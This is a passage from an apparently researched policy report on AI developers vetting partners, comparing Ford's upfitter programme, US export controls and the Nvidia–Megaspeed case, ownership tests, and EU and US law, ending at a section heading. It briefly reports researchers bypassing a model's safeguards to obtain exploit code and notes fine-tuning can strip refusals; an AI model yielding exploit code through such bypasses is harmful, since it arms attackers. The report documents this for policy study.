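Converters have a reason to accept inspections because approval brings commercial benefits. Ford's vehicle modifier programme covered more than 200 companies by 2017, according to Work Truck's *Ford Adds Electrification to Vehicle Modifier Program* (2017), and Ford assessed each of their locations on site. That year Ford extended the programme to companies that install hybrid systems, whose customers then keep Ford's warranty on the engine and transmission. Ford also no longer limits how many chassis preferred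 companies can buy under the programme, now called Ford Pro Upfitter, according to Truck and Trailer Guide's *Shyft Group Achieves Ford Pro Upfitter Designation*. An AI developer could similarly offer higher usage limits to partners that pass a closer review.

A Ford executive says in Trailer-Body Builders' *Ford Initiates QVM Program in Canada* (2000) that the company's approval programme is a contract with the converter and doesn't certify individual vehicles. In the 2009 requirements, Ford makes no judgement about whether any particular limousine is safe and holds the builder "solely responsible". This presumably protects Ford from lawsuits, but a passenger who sees that a builder is Ford-approved may well think Ford has checked the car.

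It's hard to say how many accidents the programme has prevented. Daus says it provides safety but gives no accident figures, and a simple comparison of approved and unapproved builders would be misleading if the more careful builders are the ones that apply for approval. The programme also doesn't cover a company that buys an ordinary Ford and stretches it without asking anyone. New York City closes part of that gap by requiring limousine owners to prove that a builder approved by the manufacturer did the work.

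Ford vets the builder, but other people own and drive the car for years afterwards. In October 2018 a stretched 2001 Ford Excursion crashed in Schoharie, New York, killing 20 people. It had failed a state inspection the month before, partly because of its brakes, and the driver didn't have the right licence. Daus wrote about the crash before investigators had established its cause. But even with a perfect inspection of the conversion in 2001, Ford couldn't have known who would be maintaining the brakes 17 years later.

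## What does know-your-customer practice in export control teach?

Ford vets the company that converts a car, but not the people who will drive it. American exporters of sensitive goods, such as advanced chips or machine tools, must also judge who will end up with the goods and what they will do with them. Exporters make this judgement about their own customers, whose business they want, and AI developers do the same when they vet partners.

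The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs US export controls on goods with both civilian and military uses. Whether a sale needs a government licence depends on the product, the country, the recipient and the end use (what someone finally does with the product).

### How an exporter screens a buyer

The exporter first checks the government's lists for everyone involved in the sale, including the shipping agent and the final user. For chips, the most important is the Entity List, which names organisations that exporters may supply only with a licence. The check takes minutes, but it finds only organisations that officials have already listed and that still use the listed names. In 2024 BIS added eight Hong Kong addresses to the list, because shell companies can change their names faster than officials can list them.

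The exporter may also ask for an end-use statement, in which the buyer declares what it will use the product for, where it will keep it, and that it won't pass it on without permission. A dishonest buyer can still sign one, but the statement gives the exporter specific claims to check and makes it harder for a buyer who breaks it to claim a misunderstanding. OpenAI gets much the same benefit when Daybreak applicants certify their answers.

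An exporter can break the law by selling with "knowledge" of a forbidden end use, even if the buyer isn't on any list. Under the Export Administration Regulations, knowledge includes "an awareness of a high probability" that something is true, and officials can infer that awareness if the exporter consciously disregarded facts or avoided learning them. Lawyers call this wilful blindness. A salesman who avoids asking questions because he suspects that a buyer will send chips on to a military laboratory may be as liable as if the buyer had told him.

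Under BIS's guidance, exporters can generally take a buyer's word unless they come across a red flag, a fact about the buyer or the order that requires them to inquire further. If the answers don't resolve the doubt, the exporter should hold the sale or take the matter to BIS.

BIS publishes examples of red flags, such as a small bakery ordering sophisticated computers. A buyer may not know how the product performs but want it anyway, or may turn down the usual installation and training. A buyer may also offer cash for an expensive item that buyers normally finance, or give a shipping agent as the final destination. In 2025 BIS added red flags for AI chips, such as a data centre that can't confirm it has enough power and cooling to run them.

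Many of these warning signs would work for AI partners. A two-person marketing agency that wants to fine-tune a model on virology papers resembles the bakery. A company that says it is building a medical product but refuses free help with its safety filters resembles the buyer who doesn't want training. Neither fact proves wrongdoing, and the agency may have a client in vaccines. A published list helps because a salesperson who sees a warning sign knows that someone has to ask about it.

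BIS also warns companies against "self-blinding", for example by telling sales staff to discourage customers from discussing how they will use a product. BIS can treat what one employee knows as known to the whole firm. Under the same principle, an AI developer couldn't excuse itself by saying that its sales team didn't know about suspicious traffic its abuse team had seen. Zero data retention is a harder case, because the developer gives up the information most likely to raise a red flag. The developer would need a substitute, such as the automated screening that OpenAI requires for its most sensitive cyber model.

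### What officials find when they check

BIS relies partly on exporters, but its officers also carry out end-use checks, visiting a foreign buyer before BIS grants a licence or after the goods arrive. After delivery, they try to confirm that the goods are where they should be and that the buyer is using them as promised.

Government checks reach very few buyers. In June, the Commerce Department's inspector general reported that officers from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) verify less than 1% of the items exported each year to China and Hong Kong (Commerce OIG, 2026). If BIS checked 1% of shipments at random, a smuggler who made ten shipments would have about a 10% chance of facing any check (1 − 0.99¹⁰). BIS can improve those odds by choosing suspicious shipments, but a May audit of controls on Russia and Belarus found weaknesses in how it picked high-risk shipments, rated the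 results and followed up on violations (Commerce OIG, 2026).

The State Department runs a similar programme for arms exports, called Blue Lantern. More than a third of the cases it closed in fiscal year 2024 were unfavourable, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Defense export checks find continued problems*. The share fell below a third in fiscal year 2025, according to the law firm's *Defense export checks find compliance improvements*.

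These results don't show that a third of foreign arms buyers are crooks, because the State Department picks cases that already look risky, and an unfavourable result can mean only that a buyer refused to cooperate or that an undeclared company was involved. Still, these buyers had good reason to expect scrutiny, and many were involved in transactions that an exporter had already screened. An AI developer that never checks its partners after approving them shouldn't assume that its approvals were right.

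BIS can restrict exports to buyers who can't or won't let its officers in, without having to prove that anything is missing. Under a 2022 policy, if a foreign government prevents a check for 60 days, BIS can begin adding the company to its Unverified List, which makes exports to it harder. After another 60 days, BIS can begin moving the company to the Entity List. A developer could write a similar clause into the licence for its model's weights, so that a partner that keeps postponing an audit automatically stops receiving new versions.

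### Three ways to count ownership

A company on a restricted-party list can buy through a subsidiary that isn't on it. Governments deal with this through ownership tests, which treat a company as restricted when restricted parties own more than a set share of it.

Suppose A is a restricted firm and the threshold is 50%. A owns 60% of B, and B owns 55% of C. Under a cascading test, B counts as restricted because A owns most of it, and C does too because B owns most of C. Another test multiplies the shares along the chain, which gives A 33% of C (60% × 55%), so C can buy freely.

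| Who owns what | Cascading test | Multiplying test |
|---|---|---|
| A owns 60% of B; B owns 55% of C | C is restricted | 60% × 55% = 33%, so C is not restricted |
| A owns 45% of B and 10% of C; B owns the other 90% of C | B is not restricted, so only A's 10% counts and neither is C | 45% × 90% + 10% = 50.5%, so C is restricted |
| A and another restricted firm each own 30% of C | C is restricted only if the test adds their shares | The same |

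Cascading roughly measures control, since A can choose B's directors and B can choose C's. Multiplying measures financial interest, since A would receive about a third of C's profits. Cascading is usually the better test for a developer concerned about control. The second row shows that it isn't always the stricter test, because it can miss a company in which A has the larger financial interest.

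The third row is the easiest to exploit. If a test counts each owner's stake separately, two restricted firms can split a subsidiary so that each stays under the limit. Percentage tests also miss a founder who owns a tenth of the shares but controls most of the votes.

### Commerce's 50% rule and Anthropic's

The Treasury has long used a 50% test for financial sanctions, and since 2014 it has added together the shares held by different sanctioned owners. Commerce had no such test and treated a subsidiary as separate from a parent on the Entity List, although it considered the connection a red flag.

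In September 2025, BIS published its Affiliates Rule, which extended restrictions to companies at least 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by listed parties. The restrictions passed down through each level of ownership that met this threshold, and the rule combined the stakes of different listed owners. It also made exporters responsible for establishing ownership. If an exporter knew that a buyer had a listed owner but not how large the stake was, it had to find out or apply for a licence.

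The rule was in force for about six weeks. The government suspended it for a year from November 10, 2025 as part of a trade truce with China, and has since extended the suspension to January 10, 2027, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). Miller & Chevalier's *BIS export controls 2025 year review and 2026 mid year update* (2026) describes a wider shift towards using export controls as a tool of foreign policy. A developer that copies the government's ownership test would therefore be adopting a rule that the government could suspend in a trade negotiation.

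Anthropic adopted its own test in September 2025, a few weeks before BIS did. It had already barred customers in certain countries, including China, but Chinese companies could still get access through subsidiaries elsewhere. Anthropic extended the ban to organisations controlled by owners from those countries, wherever the organisations operate. This includes any organisation more than 50% owned, "directly or indirectly", by companies headquartered there.

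Anthropic's test covers far more owners than BIS's because it counts any company based in China, not only those on a government list. Its threshold is slightly looser, at "more than 50%" rather than BIS's "50% or more", so a joint venture owned equally by a Chinese and a French company would meet only BIS's threshold.

The announcement doesn't define "indirectly", which could mean cascading or multiplying, so it's unclear whether C in the first example would be allowed. It's also unclear whether Anthropic adds the shares of two unrelated Chinese investors, or how it treats shares held by individuals and state funds. The majority test is only one example of control, but Anthropic doesn't explain what else would count or what evidence of ownership a customer must provide. This vagueness lets Anthropic refuse a company that has arranged its shares to fall just under the limit, but it also makes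 it hard for an honest company with a 40% Chinese shareholder to predict whether it will be allowed.

### Renting a chip from abroad

For years, Chinese companies that couldn't buy advanced American chips could rent them. BIS advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing power through the cloud wasn't an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A data centre in Malaysia could therefore buy the chips and let customers in Shanghai use them over the internet. An AI developer's interface similarly lets customers use a model without having a copy of it.

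The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed much of this gap with a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026. The rule's stated purpose is to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions (BIS, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026).

A seller now needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre that provides large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, including China. The same applies if a company's ultimate parent is headquartered there, so a Singapore subsidiary of a Shanghai firm is treated like its parent. This test is simpler than adding up ownership percentages, but it may miss a company based elsewhere that ten Chinese investors own equally, since none of them is its parent.

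The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's total processing performance is roughly its top speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, scores about 15,800, so the limit equals about 760 H100s. A large AI data centre has many thousands. Operators can't get under the limit by spreading a customer's computing across several sites, because the rule combines the totals of data centres that work together, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

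The rule also covers what happens after the sale. Suppose a data centre in Thailand buys chips to serve Thai banks, and two years later gives the space to a Chinese AI company. According to Morrison Foerster, this change of use can itself require a licence, even if whoever has the chips by then took no part in the original sale. Data centres that already served such customers above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence.

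This rule is unusual because it makes a chip seller responsible for what it knows about its customers' customers, or "sub-customers" in the terms used for AI. But the seller is liable only for what it knows, in the broad legal sense, and a data centre may not tell it much. The rule applies to chips, and whether similar controls should apply to AI models is a separate legal question. Nvidia's experience with one buyer suggests how difficult such a duty can be.

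### Megaspeed before the halt

Megaspeed is a Singapore cloud company that rents out computers built around Nvidia's chips. It began in 2023 as an offshoot of a Chinese video-game company, 7Road, and The New York Times reported in October 2025 that it had bought about $2 billion of Nvidia's products. A new company with a background in games that suddenly places enormous orders for restricted technology resembles BIS's example of a small bakery ordering sophisticated computers. But the orders could also have been innocent, since demand for AI computing was growing very quickly and many cloud companies were new.

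The Department of Justice (2026) gave the official timeline in a joint statement with the Commerce Department. Commerce noticed suspicious activity and opened an investigation in 2024. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents and Singapore police visited Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took over with a criminal investigation.

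Nvidia's representatives have given different reasons for the halt. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told senators that Megaspeed had resisted Nvidia's attempt to inspect some equipment, parts of which were still in boxes, according to The News International's *Nvidia cut off Megaspeed after resistance to AI chip inspections, Huang says* (2026). He said that Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, made the decision and told him afterwards. But according to Stanciuc's *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (2026), Teter reportedly told a White House official in 2026 that the reason was bad publicity around Alice Huang. Both reasons could be true, and the request from investigators a month earlier may have contributed to the decision.

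If Jensen Huang's account is right, Nvidia did what BIS's guidance recommends. It saw a red flag, asked questions, didn't like the response and stopped selling, long before any government list required it to. Huang couldn't tell the senators whether Nvidia had informed Commerce of its concerns.

### Chips that arrived after the halt

Nvidia says that it halted all sales and shipments to Megaspeed in June 2025 and that the halt remains in force. Bloomberg found Malaysian trade records showing that in November 2025 Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, worth about $787 million.

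Nvidia's spokesman said Commerce had since allowed it to send Megaspeed parts and replacements, but 17,544 of the newest chips seems like too many for that purpose. Nvidia mostly sells to manufacturers, who build the chips into servers and sell those on, so the chips may have come from a manufacturer's stock or an earlier order. Nobody has publicly established which. Either way, a ban at the top of the supply chain doesn't seem to have stopped deliveries at the bottom. Similarly, a company that an AI developer bans from its own interface may still get the model through a reseller.

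Nvidia's inspections are also in doubt. In mid-November 2025 it told Bloomberg that it had checked Megaspeed's inventory and that all the equipment was in its proper place. By Nvidia's account, US officials had also said, when it asked them, that it didn't have to stop supplying Megaspeed. That is hard to reconcile with a ban that was already five months old, unless Nvidia had asked before June. In December it said it had checked more warehouses containing the missing hardware, but it did not say how many chips it found.

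According to Stanciuc, Bloomberg also found that the count Nvidia gave US officials of the chips Megaspeed bought through hardware partners was 50,000 too low. Nvidia had also told Washington that it visited eight data centre operators, but two of them said they had no Megaspeed hardware. The Next Web, which published Stanciuc's article, hadn't independently verified Bloomberg's reporting, and there may be ordinary explanations, such as equipment that had moved. But an inspector who starts with a total that is too low can find every chip on the list and still miss tens of thousands.

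Megaspeed denies breaking the law. It says it cooperated with US inspections and has hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its chips, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). A census is the right test, but Megaspeed chose the firm and is presumably paying it, just as the Gujarati factories chose and paid their auditors.

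### The Entity List and the Senate

On November 23, 2026, Commerce added Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List, citing a "significant risk" that they were or would become involved in diverting advanced chips. It will normally refuse licences to supply these companies. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out that the rule contains no finding that Megaspeed had diverted any chips.

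Commerce listed Megaspeed about 17 months after Nvidia banned it. An exporter that relied only on list checks would have cleared the company throughout that time. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said four departments had wanted to list it for months (Stanciuc, 2026, *US blacklists Megaspeed*). With the Affiliates Rule suspended, Commerce also had to name each related company separately, so an unidentified eighth company would not be covered.

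Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). He thought the smuggling was happening further down the supply chain. When a senator asked about companies that rent out computing power, he replied that their users were "not my customers" and that knowing the end users was a real problem. He said Nvidia was still investigating companies linked to Megaspeed, some of which it had learned about from recent reporting.

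Jensen Huang said in his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), that he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer that "it believed was diverting or would divert" them to China. This claim is narrower than it may appear, because under the export rules a company can have knowledge of something it doesn't quite believe, if it was aware of a high probability or avoided finding out. That doesn't mean Nvidia broke the rules. A Justice Department official told Newsweek on the day of the hearing that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia.

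It is well established that officials investigated Megaspeed, that Nvidia put it on a no-sell list and that Commerce later judged it a serious risk. The accounts of the later imports and the faulty count come from Bloomberg's reporting. The central allegation, that Megaspeed sent restricted chips to China, remains unproven. 黃 (2026) noted in *Megaspeed案 美轉刑事調查* that the joint statement announced no charges and gave no number of chips. Evidence that Chinese companies had used Megaspeed's computers remotely would not be enough to show an export violation, because until November 2026 BIS's published position was that renting out computing power wasn't an export. The new rule includes claims about whether some earlier arrangements were legal, but Morrison Foerster call these claims contestable.

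### When the seller is the judge

*An Edit of Jensen Huang Testimony* (Decoding Fox News, 2026) reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren accused Huang of spending years increasing Nvidia's profits at the expense of national security. Even if she is wrong, Nvidia had a conflict of interest. Megaspeed was one of its bigger customers, and Nvidia was responsible for deciding whether to trust Megaspeed, inspecting its equipment and telling the government what Megaspeed had bought. Even an honest company can do this badly, because accepting a reassuring answer lets a sale go ahead, while asking more questions delays it.

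The conflict was also personal. Jensen Huang has admitted an affair with Alice Huang. He says that he never gave her confidential information and didn't believe Megaspeed was diverting chips. Reported US suspicions that she has ties to Chinese intelligence are unproven, and China has called them "groundless", according to The Straits Times' *US blacklists S’pore-based chip firm Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). Even if his account is true, he was the wrong person to judge this customer. He says Teter made the decision, which supports giving such decisions to a legal or compliance team with the power to stop a sale.

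The team also has to be independent of the customer relationship when it deals with the government. The New York Times reported that Commerce halted its investigation and passed it to the Justice Department after Teter contacted investigators and told them that senior Commerce officials had agreed to the contact. Commerce officials deny that the senior officials interfered or told investigators to share information with Nvidia. Whoever is right, a company's lawyer who contacts investigators about a major customer will find it hard to appear neutral.

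Fines may not correct the incentive. The Bureau of Industry and Security imposed about $324 million in civil and criminal penalties across all export cases in 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. That total is less than half the reported value of the chips Megaspeed imported in one month. The threat of prison and public disgrace is probably a stronger deterrent.

Sellers usually have better information than governments and can move faster, which is a reason for sellers to keep doing the vetting. Nvidia, despite its conflicts of interest, acted in June 2025, while Commerce opened its investigation in 2024 and did not list the company until late 2026. But a seller lacks a good reason to keep looking once it finds a reassuring answer. In this case, journalists gave Nvidia a reason by comparing its figures with trade records and telephoning the data centres. An AI developer could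 arrange for an outsider to make similar checks on a sample of its partners.

Nvidia has since created positions for a chief compliance officer and a vice president of global intelligence, and its board has set up a committee on national security and export control. It has also developed Fleet Intelligence, a technology to verify the identity and location of its chips, though Huang told the senators that not every customer or country would accept it. An AI developer that licenses its weights is worse off than Nvidia, because a partner can copy a model and still show an inspector the original, whereas a stolen chip would be missing.

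## Does any law require developers to vet partners?

Neither the EU nor the United States has a general law that requires an AI developer to check what its partners are building or whether they are competent to build it. Sanctions law comes closest to a duty to screen. American companies in every industry are barred from doing business with people and firms under Treasury sanctions, so a developer has to check its customers and their owners against the government's lists.

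Some other laws require developers to give partners information, and others make developers liable when a product injures someone. The liability laws don't mention vetting, but they give developers a reason to vet partners.

| Law | Must the developer screen partners? | Whom must it inform? | What can it have to pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | No | Partners and regulators | Fines |
| EU Product Liability Directive | No | Nobody, unless a court orders it to disclose evidence | Compensation to injured people |
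| US sanctions | In effect, against lists | Nobody in advance | Penalties for dealing with a listed party |
| US export controls | Only where a particular rule or order applies | Commerce, when it needs a licence | Penalties for a forbidden export |
| California and New York AI laws | No | The public and state officials | Fines |

### What European developers must tell their partners

In the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, a "provider" is a company that puts a model or a finished AI system on the European market under its own name. A developer is normally the provider of its model, and a partner is normally the provider of the product it builds.

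*Article 53* of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose model to write documentation for companies that intend to build on it, and to keep that documentation up to date. The documentation must give those companies a good understanding of what the model can and can't do. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, it covers the model's intended tasks, acceptable use policy, technical specifications, integration instructions, and the type and origin of its training data. The provider must offer the documentation without waiting for a company to ask.

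A developer must tell a toymaker what its model is for, but it doesn't have to ask what the toy is for or whether anyone at the toymaker has read the documentation. The American rules on unfinished trucks have the same weakness.

Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers that break these duties up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Partners can also lodge complaints. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models they released before August 2025 into compliance.

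Openly licensed models are exempt from the documentation duty unless they are among the most powerful, which the Act calls models with "systemic risk". In its July guidelines, the European Commission (2025) lets a developer verify the identity of people who download an open model without losing the exemption. But the developer may not discriminate unfairly, for example by country of origin, and may use the personal data it collects only for security. A developer that turned away Chinese companies, as Anthropic does, would risk losing the exemption.

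### When the partner takes over the developer's duties

The Act's heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, education or biometric identification. According to the European Commission's *Article 25*, another company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on one, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that the system becomes high-risk.

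If a company sells a general chatbot to employers for rejecting job applicants, it has changed the chatbot's purpose, so it becomes the provider and takes on the provider's duties. The original provider no longer counts as the provider but must help the company. A July 2026 amendment to the Act specifies that this help includes technical documentation, information about known limitations and ways the system fails, and access for testing.

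The original provider can avoid all of this by clearly specifying that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. It doesn't have to check whether anyone obeys. The exemption rewards a developer for writing a ban into its terms, as Google did with children's products, and gives it no reason to find out who ignores it. The hiring company would still be responsible for its tool, but it would have to show without the developer's help that the tool was safe.

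Under a different rule, when a partner builds a high-risk product on a supplier's model, the two companies must agree in writing on the information, access and other assistance the partner needs. The July amendments added AI models to the list of supplies this rule covers, and developers of open general-purpose models aren't exempt. This is the closest the AI Act comes to making developers ask what a partner is building, since a developer can hardly sign such an agreement without knowing. The developer still doesn't have to judge whether the partner can build the product safely.

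The duty is also hard to apply to long chains. In *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, Schnurr (2026) points out that a partner that gets its model through a cloud service has a contract with the cloud provider but perhaps none with the developer. An AI agent may also call on a web service whose owner does not know it is supplying a high-risk system. Schnurr worries that suppliers will refuse to serve high-risk products if their duties seem uncertain or excessive. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft are among the companies that gave support or input to the paper's series, and they have an interest in light duties. The worry is still reasonable, because a supplier can refuse by adding one line to its terms.

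None of these rules on high-risk systems applies yet. The July amendments postponed them from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027 for the listed fields, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). For AI built into products that already have their own EU safety rules, they take effect on August 2, 2028. A system already on the market by the relevant date is generally exempt unless someone substantially modifies it.

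### How much retraining makes a partner a provider?

A partner that fine-tunes a general-purpose model could in principle become the provider of a new model, with its own duties under Article 53 of the AI Act. The Act doesn't specify when this happens. In its guidelines, the European Commission says it happens when the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats a modification that uses more than a third of the original model's training compute as an indication of such a change.

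Hardly any fine-tuning comes close. Developers measure training text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and training takes roughly six arithmetic operations for each parameter and each token. Suppose a partner tunes a model with 70 billion parameters on 100 million tokens, about as much text as several hundred novels:

6 × 70 billion × 100 million = about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations

If the developer trained the original on 15 trillion tokens, that took:

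6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion = about 6 × 10²⁴ operations

A third of this is about 2 × 10²⁴, or 50,000 times what the partner used. The number of parameters is the same in both lines, so they differ only in the amount of text. To reach the threshold, the partner would have to train the model on 5 trillion tokens.

Developers often keep their training compute secret. A partner that doesn't know the figure and can't estimate it uses a fixed threshold instead. This is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other model. If the 70-billion-parameter model doesn't have systemic risk, the partner's threshold falls to about 3 × 10²², roughly 60 times lower than the one based on the model's actual training compute. The partner in the example would still be about 800 times below the fixed threshold.

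Even a partner that crosses the threshold has to document only its own changes and the data it added. But if the model it modifies has systemic risk, the partner takes on all the duties for such models, including notifying the Commission.

Compute is a poor measure of danger, since a modification as small as Qi's ten examples can remove a model's safeguards.

The Commission admits that few modifications currently meet its criterion and that it may change its approach. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. A modification that used little compute but removed a model's refusals might therefore count as a significant change in systemic risk. Officials would still be unlikely to pursue the partner, because the Commission's FAQ describes the one-third rule as the specific test.

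If the partner isn't the provider, the developer's own risk assessment has to cover the partner's change. The Commission justifies the threshold partly by saying that a developer can't reasonably foresee the effects of larger modifications, which implies that it should foresee the effects of smaller ones. When the developer hosts the fine-tuning, the guidelines suggest that it may itself count as the one modifying the model because it controls the weights, even if a partner chose the data.

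Williams and colleagues recommended something similar a few months before the guidelines came out. They considered putting duties on the companies that modify models, putting them on the original developers, or relying on voluntary guidance and ordinary negligence law. Because modifiers are numerous and varied, and many are small, the researchers expected rules on developers to be necessary. They wanted rules on modifiers only where modifiers could still raise the risk to an unacceptable level. They also warned that developers might respond to rules by forbidding too much.

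### Vetted access in the Code of Practice

Developers of models with systemic risk must assess and reduce those risks. The law presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A developer can show compliance by following a voluntary code, which covers these risks in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*. The experts who led the drafting assumed that the chapter would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies.

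The chapter mentions vetting once, in a list of example safety measures. A developer might stage access to a model "by limiting API access to vetted users", by widening access gradually as it learns how people use the model, or by not releasing the weights at first. A company that signs the code can choose other measures, such as filters. The chapter gives no standard for what vetting should involve.

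The code could still make vetting necessary in some cases. Companies that sign it promise to release a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable, and to use safeguards that withstand attacks, including attempts to remove them by fine-tuning. If a developer's tests show that its filters can't withstand such attacks, the only acceptable option may be to release the model just to customers it has vetted. OpenAI and Anthropic have made much the same judgement about their cyber models.

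Signing also commits a developer to tell partners and users about direct channels for reporting serious incidents. Snapchat's users had no such channel to OpenAI when My AI gave a bad answer.

### Paying for injuries in Europe

The EU's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, sets new rules on who pays when a defective product injures someone. It covers products that reach the market after December 8, 2026, and counts software as a product. Its preamble treats the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer, according to DataGuidance.

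An injured person has to prove only that the product was defective and caused the harm, not that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it isn't as safe as people are entitled to expect, given the needs of the group it is meant for. Harm includes medically recognised damage to psychological health.

Suppose a talking toy bear explains to a child how to light a match, and the child is burned. The toymaker is liable if the bear was defective. The model's developer may be liable too, because the directive also covers the maker of a defective component. It defines components to include digital services that a product needs to function, and the bear can't talk without the model. If both companies are liable, the family could claim the full amount from either.

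The developer would have a good defence if the fault lay in the bear's design. A model that explains matches to adults may be working as it should, and the mistake may have been putting it in a toy without a filter. But the model would look defective if the developer had told toymakers that it would recognise children and adjust its answers, and it didn't.

No contract can limit what the injured person may claim. OpenAI's position that toymakers are responsible for keeping children safe wouldn't bind the family. OpenAI could try to recover any damages it paid from the toymaker, but would probably get little if the toymaker were bankrupt. The directive therefore gives developers a financial reason to check whether a partner is competent and insured, as Ford does with limousine builders, although careful vetting is not in itself a defence.

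The directive also treats a company as a product's manufacturer if it substantially modifies the product outside the original manufacturer's control and then sells it. Where product safety law sets no threshold, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's risk assessment didn't foresee, and also creates or increases a hazard. This test doesn't depend on compute, unlike the Commission's one-third guideline, which applies only to the AI Act. A partner could therefore be far below the AI Act's threshold for a provider and still have to pay compensation as a manufacturer.

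However, a modification remains within the manufacturer's control if the manufacturer authorised it. On a plain reading, a developer that licenses its weights and permits fine-tuning could stay liable if the result is dangerous, and couldn't argue that the defect appeared only after it handed over the model. It wouldn't be liable for a thief's modifications, because it didn't authorise them. No court has yet applied these rules to an AI model, but they give developers a reason to vet partners before permitting them to fine-tune.

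### The order to keep foreigners off Fable 5

For 18 days in June 2026, the US government told a developer whom to exclude. Researchers at Amazon had bypassed the safeguards of Anthropic's Fable 5 and got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. When the government learned of their report, it placed Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under export controls.

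The order Anthropic received on June 12 barred foreign nationals anywhere, including the company's own foreign employees, from using either model, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. The Commerce Department gave the company 90 minutes to comply, the law firm HSF Kramer reports. Anthropic couldn't tell which users were foreign nationals, so it shut off both models for everyone.

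Anthropic disputed how serious the problem was. It said that every model it tested, including its much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. It still trained a new filter that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. On June 26 the government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 again (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

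Checking the nationality of every partner's employees might not have been enough. According to Greenberg Traurig, companies might have to control the requests their products send to a model automatically, as well as people logging in. On that reading, somebody would have had to establish the nationality of each pupil using a homework tutor that ran on Fable 5.

Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect data on citizenship and nationality. Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued the government over the loss of access. Both law firms describe the order as the first use of export controls on a frontier AI model. HSF Kramer sees it as part of a trend in which Commerce increasingly sends individual companies letters that impose licence requirements on them alone, so a developer may have no published rule to prepare for.

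### Federal rules before and after the order

Ten days before the export-control order, the White House had promised a lighter approach in Executive Order 14409 of June 2. The executive order set up a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government up to 30 days to examine an advanced model before release, and it expressly rules out mandatory licensing or pre-clearance. The framework covers model testing, and HSF Kramer's account mentions no duty to screen customers. The firm doubts that the framework is really voluntary, since Anthropic had shown the government its model in advance and still came under export controls. A developer that wants to avoid the same treatment may restrict its first customers when officials ask, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6.

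Commerce no longer has an export classification for model weights. Exporters use classification numbers to find out whether a product needs a licence, and a January 2025 rule created one, 4E091, for certain AI models. Commerce announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce that rule. According to Morrison Foerster, it deleted the classification on November 19, 2026, in a rule that also restricts remote access to advanced chips.

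If Commerce had enforced the classification, a developer licensing the weights of a covered model to a foreign company might have needed a licence, and would have had to find out where the weights were going and who would use them. The developer does not have to make this model-specific check now, but the rules on listed buyers and forbidden end uses may still apply. The deletion does not prevent Commerce from sending another order like the one in June.

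### State laws and the SAFE AI Act

Neither California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, nor New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, requires developers to vet partners. Both laws require large developers to publish a framework for managing serious risks and to report safety incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). But California can fine a large developer that doesn't follow its own framework, so the state can enforce any partner vetting that the framework includes.

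A bill proposed in Congress, the SAFE AI Act, would go further by making developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). In early December it was a discussion draft with one Republican backer. If the final text covered models running inside partners' products, a developer might have to pay when a careless partner's AI agent deleted a stranger's files. But it might not have to pay when a fraudster used the model to write scam messages, because the model would be doing what its user intended. Developers would therefore have more reason to check whether partners are competent than whether they are honest.

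## What has vetting been shown to prevent?

No AI developer has published good evidence of how much misuse its vetting prevents. Developers have disclosed many cases in which people they had barred gained access anyway, and a few in which such people seem to have been unable to access a restricted model. The most rigorous tests of customer screening come from other industries, and most of the screening did badly in them.

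### Why prevention is hard to measure

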